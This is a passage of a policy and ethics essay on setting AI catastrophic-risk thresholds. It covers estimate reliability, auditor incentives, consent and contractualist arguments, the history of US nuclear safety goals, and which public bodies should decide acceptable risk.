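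A strict enough burden of proof becomes a ban, since tests can't demonstrate very low risks. A developer could also fairly complain that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. When a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough and disputed probabilities. The essay also considers the worry that anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. This would be a problem if the claimed probabilities were tiny, but the probabilities claimed for AI are not.

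Comparing options requires the least certainty about the probability. A developer choosing between two filters doesn't need to know how many terrorists there are, because the number is the same for both. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about AI that lets many moderately skilled attackers do what only elite ones can do now. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack in 2026 costing at least $10 billion roughly tripled when they assumed such AI was widely available. Someone who distrusts their starting figure could still accept that the risk would roughly triple.

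But the best of several options can still be terrible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which developing advanced AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative judgements rather than forecasts. Anyone who accepted them should prefer the cap, but would need some limit to conclude that 40% is still far too high.

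### The incentive to estimate low

A limit stops a company from deciding afterwards that its risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a new reason to report a low risk. The company can do this without lying. If an analyst lowers the estimate for each of five steps by 30%, the overall risk estimate is about six times lower, yet each figure may still look reasonable.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or make their own, and that companies use more assessors, including outsiders. They also suggest having a different person assess each step, so that no assessor could easily tell which answer would get the model approved. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much the model helps with the initial idea, another how much it helps to acquire the material, and so on through production to release.

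This works only if the company can't choose assessors it expects to be optimistic. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external audits, the developer selects and pays the auditor, defines the scope, and may be able to block publication of bad results. The proposed remedies include pooled funding, having the regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Regulators could also track assessors' accuracy. An assessor who repeatedly underestimates how soon users will get past a new filter should have less influence on estimates of rarer events.

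### How reliable an estimate has to be

The same estimate can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another:

| Use | What the estimate has to get right | Is this realistic now? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between safeguards | Which option has the lower risk | Often, if the options share the same unknowns |
| Triggering an outside review | Whether the risk could plausibly exceed the limit | Yes |
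| Setting a capability threshold | The risk to within about a factor of ten | Perhaps for common cyberattacks, not for loss of control |
| Deciding a release by itself | Which side of the limit the risk is on, even after allowing for a flawed argument | Only if the risk is far above the limit |

The factor of ten is a rule of thumb. In the biological example, a tenfold error in the number of attackers moved the threshold from a threefold improvement to a 20% improvement, and a larger error would leave evaluators with little idea of what to test for.

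The last row is lopsided because it is easier to show that a risk is too high than that it is low enough. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate is 1 in 50, the model fails even if the estimate is 1,000 times too high. If the estimate is 1 in 10 million, the model seems to pass easily, but a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed could be enough to bring the risk up to the limit. A regulator could therefore justify blocking a release with quite rough evidence, but a developer seeking approval based on a numerical estimate would need several independent arguments for it.

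## Who is entitled to set the limit for everyone else?

Even if a developer produced several independent arguments that its model added less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, a farmer in Kenya could still ask who decided that 1 in 100,000 was acceptable. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, and their governments decide how freely they may do so. If an American model helped to start a pandemic that killed the same share of people in every country, about 96% of the deaths would occur outside the United States. A disaster that permanently damaged civilisation would also harm people not yet born.

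*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that adding up expected gains and losses makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for some advantage and exposing someone else to the same risk for the same purpose. Most people do make that distinction. A climber may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to reach a summit, but may not impose that risk on a stranger to get there.

Someone might be entitled to impose a risk on another person if that person consents, if any reasonable person in her position would consent, if she is compensated, or if a public body that answers to her decides to allow it.

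### Consent from eight billion people

A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who has agreed to it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers believe in a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed, but that attempts to define the right against risk run into notorious puzzles. An obvious difficulty is that almost everything people do, including driving, puts someone else at some risk.

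Requiring unanimous consent to the risks of AI would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people a veto. A rule could require consent only for risks above a certain size, but somebody would still have to choose that size for everyone.

Many of the people at risk can't consent. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents can consent to an operation for a child because they know her and usually put her interests first, but nobody has that relationship with people who will be born in 2200.

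### What a reasonable person would accept

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism avoids giving everyone a veto. Under this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Only reasonable objections count, so nobody can block a vaccine programme out of spite. Scanlon also compares objections person by person instead of adding them up, so small gains to millions of people can't outweigh one person's death.

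Contractualists disagree about whether to make this comparison before or after the risk plays out. Before a trip, each person faces a small risk and gains a lot of mobility, so nobody has a strong objection to driving. But some driver will certainly kill somebody, and the victim's objection to dying looks stronger than anyone's interest in getting to work. Comparing outcomes in this way would forbid nearly all driving, so many contractualists prefer to compare people's prospects beforehand.

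Under contractualism, someone who gains nothing from a model, or from the wider development of AI, could reasonably reject even a tiny risk from it, which partly restores the veto. Contractualism also gives little basis for distinguishing a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies from a separate 1 in 1,000 risk to each person, since each individual faces the same odds of death in both cases. People who would never be born can't object either, so it is hard to account for the loss of future generations, which many consider the worst thing about extinction.

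A reasonable person also needs to know what she would be agreeing to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A bus driver told that a model carries a 1 in a million risk would therefore also have to decide how much to trust the company, and reasonable people disagree about that.

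### Compensation and fair exchange

Elsewhere, Hansson answers the driving problem by arguing that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to travel.

The exchange is much less equal with frontier AI. The Kenyan farmer does nothing that puts a developer in San Francisco at comparable risk. She might still benefit overall if AI led to a better malaria vaccine, but the developer would have to show that the vaccine was likely to reach her. Showing that the world as a whole would benefit is not enough, as Fischhoff also argues.

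Compensation after a disaster requires survivors, so it would be impossible after extinction. It also requires a company that can pay. At $13 million per death, an attack that killed a million people would cause a loss of $13 trillion, far more than a court could collect from any developer.

A developer could pay people in advance instead, but somebody has to set the price. If people can refuse the money, each has a veto again. If they can't, the payment resembles the compulsory purchase of land for a railway. Governments can justify such purchases because a public authority orders them and the owner can challenge the price in court, so the justification depends on public authority as well as payment.

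### A decision by people who answer to the public

Governments regularly impose risks on people who object, such as when they license chemical plants or set speed limits. Those people usually comply because they had a vote, can go to court and can try again at the next election. Fischhoff thinks people are right to care as much about how officials reach such decisions as about the result. He warns that substituting analysis for an acceptable political process will make a controversy worse.

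Elections make American officials accountable to only about 4% of the people whom a worldwide catastrophe would threaten. If officials counted only American deaths, and all the benefits went to Americans, their break-even probability would be about 24 times higher than if they counted everyone's deaths. Elections also work by letting voters correct mistakes, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

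Officials can reduce some of these failures by counting foreign deaths in their calculations, negotiating with other countries and appointing someone to argue for future generations, whereas nobody can get individual consent from eight billion people. A public decision is therefore the most promising basis for a limit, but this leaves open which body should decide.

### Why companies should not write their own criteria

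Norwegian regulations require offshore oil operators to write their own criteria for acceptable risk, on the principle that the operator is fully responsible for finding and controlling hazards. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) criticise this practice in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*. Using expected utility theory, they conclude that if a country uses such criteria at all, the authorities should write them, because criteria written by the industry would not generally serve society as a whole.

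The earlier example of a company that can release a model now or in six months shows how the two could differ. Suppose the company keeps $400 million of the $1.3 billion that releasing it now is worth to society. If the model contributes to an attack, the company pays for the damage, up to its $20 billion in assets.

| Deaths in the attack | Loss to society | Loss to the company | Society's break-even probability | The company's break-even probability |
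|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13 billion | $13 billion | 10% | 3% |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | $20 billion | 1% | 2% |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | $20 billion | 0.01% | 2% |

The company sets a stricter limit than society would for the smallest attack, because it pays the full cost and gets less than a third of the benefit. Its limit for the largest attack is 200 times too loose, because it can't lose more than it owns. Self-regulation therefore works worst for the disasters that AI risk thresholds are mainly meant to prevent.

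Norway has not settled who should set the limit for its own oil industry. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, from Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, builds on reports from 2020 and 2021 and compares four approaches, from a regime based on general functions to extended regulatory requirements.

In 1981, Chauncey Starr, then at the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that a nuclear operator's wish to protect its investment may constrain it more strictly than the public's demand for safety, because a meltdown can destroy a very expensive reactor even if it hurts nobody outside. But Starr accepted that the government must set criteria for systems that protect the public rather than the plant, such as the containment building. Many AI safeguards also mainly protect the public. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen doesn't damage the model,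 so a filter that stops him protects other people far more than it protects the company's product.

Deciding how much risk of death is worth a given benefit is a value judgement, and technical expertise gives a company no special authority to make it. Estimating the risk does take expertise, which Koessler and colleagues describe as divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points, so each needs the other to estimate the risk. A common objection to government limits is that officials don't understand the technology. This is a reason to give regulators better information and more technical staff, so that they can check whether a company meets the limit.

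Governments' own interests are a harder problem, because a state that believes it is in a military race has reasons to prefer a loose limit. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the AI industry, give an example in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. The US Department of Defense set up a task force to create a framework for evaluating AI models, and the task force's work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Military secrecy on top of corporate secrecy also makes independent checks harder.

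Abrahamsen and Aven's reasoning is also a reason not to let such a government set the limit. The government would keep much of the benefit of leading the race while people in other countries bore most of the risk, just as the company in the example leaves everyone else to bear most of a large loss.

### What the nuclear consultation changed

American nuclear regulators offer a detailed example of a public body choosing a number. US law required them to ensure "adequate protection" but didn't define the term, and for years they approved reactors without stating how much risk remained. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives better.

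NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how a committee of expert advisers drafted trial limits in 1980, although setting the criteria was a "predominantly social and political task". The NRC then held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a proposal for public comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial, and adopted a final policy in 1986.

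NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* describes the workshop participants as invited, "knowledgeable persons" from technical, social and humane disciplines. They were not a cross-section of the public, but other people could comment once there was a draft.

The nuclear industry's trade body, the Atomic Industrial Forum, had made its own proposal in 1981, which allows a rough comparison:

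| | Industry forum, 1981 | NRC proposal, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death to someone near a plant | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 400,000 (0.1% of accident risk plus 0.1% of cancer risk) |
| Serious core damage or meltdown | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Worthwhile spending to avoid one person-rem of radiation exposure | $100 | $1,000 |

The industry's limit on individual risk was about four times looser than the other body's, and the industry would have spent a tenth as much to prevent the same exposure. This fits Abrahamsen and Aven's argument. But, as one would expect from Starr's argument, the two bodies chose the same figure for core damage, the accident in which the owner would lose its reactor.

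The 1983 revision kept the 0.1% figures but extended the goals from accidents to normal operation, and it stated that nuclear power should not add significantly to society's other risks. It also dropped the requirement that risks to society be as low as reasonably achievable. Under the 1982 draft, regulators would have compared the costs and benefits of safety improvements even at plants that met the targets, but under the revision they would do so mainly at plants that missed one.

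Two of these changes made the policy easier on operators. The NRC says it revised the policy in response to comments from its advisers, the industry and the public, so the outcome alone doesn't show who persuaded it. The consultation let critics challenge a specific number before it became policy, but it is weak evidence that ordinary people influenced that number.

The policy also excluded sabotage, because officials saw no basis for measuring the risk. An AI regulator that did the same would leave out terrorists and criminals, who are among the main reasons for having a threshold.

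### Have technologists taken over the decision?

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced democratically set limits with weaker ones. They rely on Starr's principle that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide what to accept. Starr considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts make that decision themselves.

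Khlaaf and West's main evidence is a change in how developers use engineering terms. In older industries, society's tolerance for risk determines a threshold. The most demanding class of industrial safety system, for example, may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. Engineers then write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system meets the threshold in a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework instead described a target "based on a safety case". The company would then help choose the standard and also argue that it had met it. Khlaaf and West add that warnings about China and human extinction have served to justify faster military adoption of systems that would fail established safety tests.

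The complaint about who chooses the standard is convincing, since no leading developer has published a limit that combines a probability with a severity. The word "displaced" fits general-purpose chatbots less well, because they never had a limit set democratically. It fits better when a military puts a language model into a targeting system that would otherwise have to meet existing standards. Warnings about extinction don't always favour looser rules either, since MIRI's reliability engineer used the risk of extinction to argue that the industry should stop.

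American safety thresholds were also set less democratically than Khlaaf and West suggest. They say that broad democratic deliberation produced most of them, and cite Starr's recommendation for nuclear power of an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 per year and a design target of 1 in 100 million. But Starr proposed those numbers at the Electric Power Research Institute, and the NRC adopted different ones. He was a technologist recommending how much risk the public should accept, which went beyond what his own principle allowed.

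A 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues partly answers Khlaaf and West's criticism, though it was written before the criticism appeared. Khlaaf and West include an earlier paper co-written by Markus Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors, among works that failed to address risk thresholds. The 2024 paper is entirely about risk thresholds. It calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them and encourages companies to experiment with thresholds in the meantime.

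Both sides want public bodies to set the limit, but they differ over what companies should do until then. Khlaaf and West fear that a temporary private standard will win acceptance because nothing else exists. That could happen, but a company with no stated limit also sets a precedent each time it releases a model. A published number would at least give the public something to reject. The danger would be smaller if the law made clear that regulators could replace a company's number without proving it wrong.

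### Five designs for AI

The bodies that could set a public limit have different strengths:

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness for a global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Voters can remove the people who chose the number | Foreigners have no vote |
| Expert regulator | It can check estimates and update the limit | Experts on risk are not experts on what the public values |
| Stakeholder panel | Members bring different knowledge and interests | Nobody elected them |
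| Citizens' assembly | Members resemble the public and have no product to sell | It usually can only recommend |
| International agreement | It can cover people in every country | Countries with leading AI companies can stay out |

Legislators have the clearest authority to make a value judgement for a whole country, and the Dutch parliament has done so for floods. American AI laws so far define how severe a harm must be, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. A legislature could set one figure for that probability and leave the details to a regulator, so it would not have to pass a new law for every model.

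A regulator can respond faster. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose estimate crosses the threshold might have to notify the regulator, which could then veto the release. But Fischhoff doubts that risk professionals know what the public wants, because they meet ordinary people too rarely and lead very different lives. A regulator that set the threshold alone would repeat the problem that Khlaaf and West see in companies.

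Stakeholder panels were the most popular option among the AI experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed. According to the OECD's summary, participants at the AI Action Summit also called for continuous engagement among governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public, and warned against groupthink. A panel's decisions would depend heavily on who picks its members. Developers would have the best information and full-time staff, while a charity might send one person who also has another job.

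A citizens' assembly reduces this problem by choosing members at random. None of the assemblies on AI so far has tried to set a probability, but organisers could convene a global one. If its 1,000 members matched the world's population, about 40 would be American and 350 would be from India and China combined. It would represent the people at risk far better than any national parliament does. But no government would have to obey it, and authoritarian governments might not let their citizens speak freely.

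An international agreement could bind only the governments that sign it. States that host leading developers would have the most influence over the text and the most to lose from a strict limit. Kenya's refusal to sign would not stop an American release. Some governments also don't represent their own citizens, so every state could consent to a treaty that most people haven't agreed to.

These bodies could divide the work. An assembly could recommend a range, legislatures could choose a number within it, regulators could turn the number into tests, and a treaty could stop countries from competing by loosening their limits. Such a process could easily take longer than the seven years between Three Mile Island and the final nuclear policy. Governments would therefore need a provisional limit with an expiry date, as the NRC had during its trial.

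### How to recognise a legitimate number

People with the right to set a risk threshold can still choose a bad one, so later events can't show whether the people who chose a threshold had that right. The evidence has to come from how they chose it and how others responded.

One sign that consultation on a risk limit was genuine would be that objections made a difference. The body setting the limit should publish a draft, the comments it received, and its reason for accepting or rejecting each main argument. If it changed the limit only when companies complained, the consultation was a formality for everyone else.

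Researchers could also ask people whether the process is fair, both before and after the body announces its decision. If those who wanted a stricter or looser limit than the one chosen still called the process fair, that would be much better evidence of its fairness than approval from people who got what they wanted.

The limit should also be able to block a developer from releasing a model. A limit that permits every model companies plan to release may be correct, but it looks as if the companies chose it. The test is whether a government will enforce the limit against a wealthy developer that exceeds it.

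Organisers could test whether foreigners' interests counted by giving the same evidence to two panels, one from countries with leading AI companies and one from countries without any. If the first panel accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the second only 1 in 10 million, where the profits go may have influenced the answers, although differences in wealth or culture could also explain the gap. If both panels accepted similar risks, it would be harder to argue that one group had imposed its preferences on the other.

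No survey can include future generations, so the body that sets the limit could state how much weight it gave them and publish what the limit would have been with a different weight.
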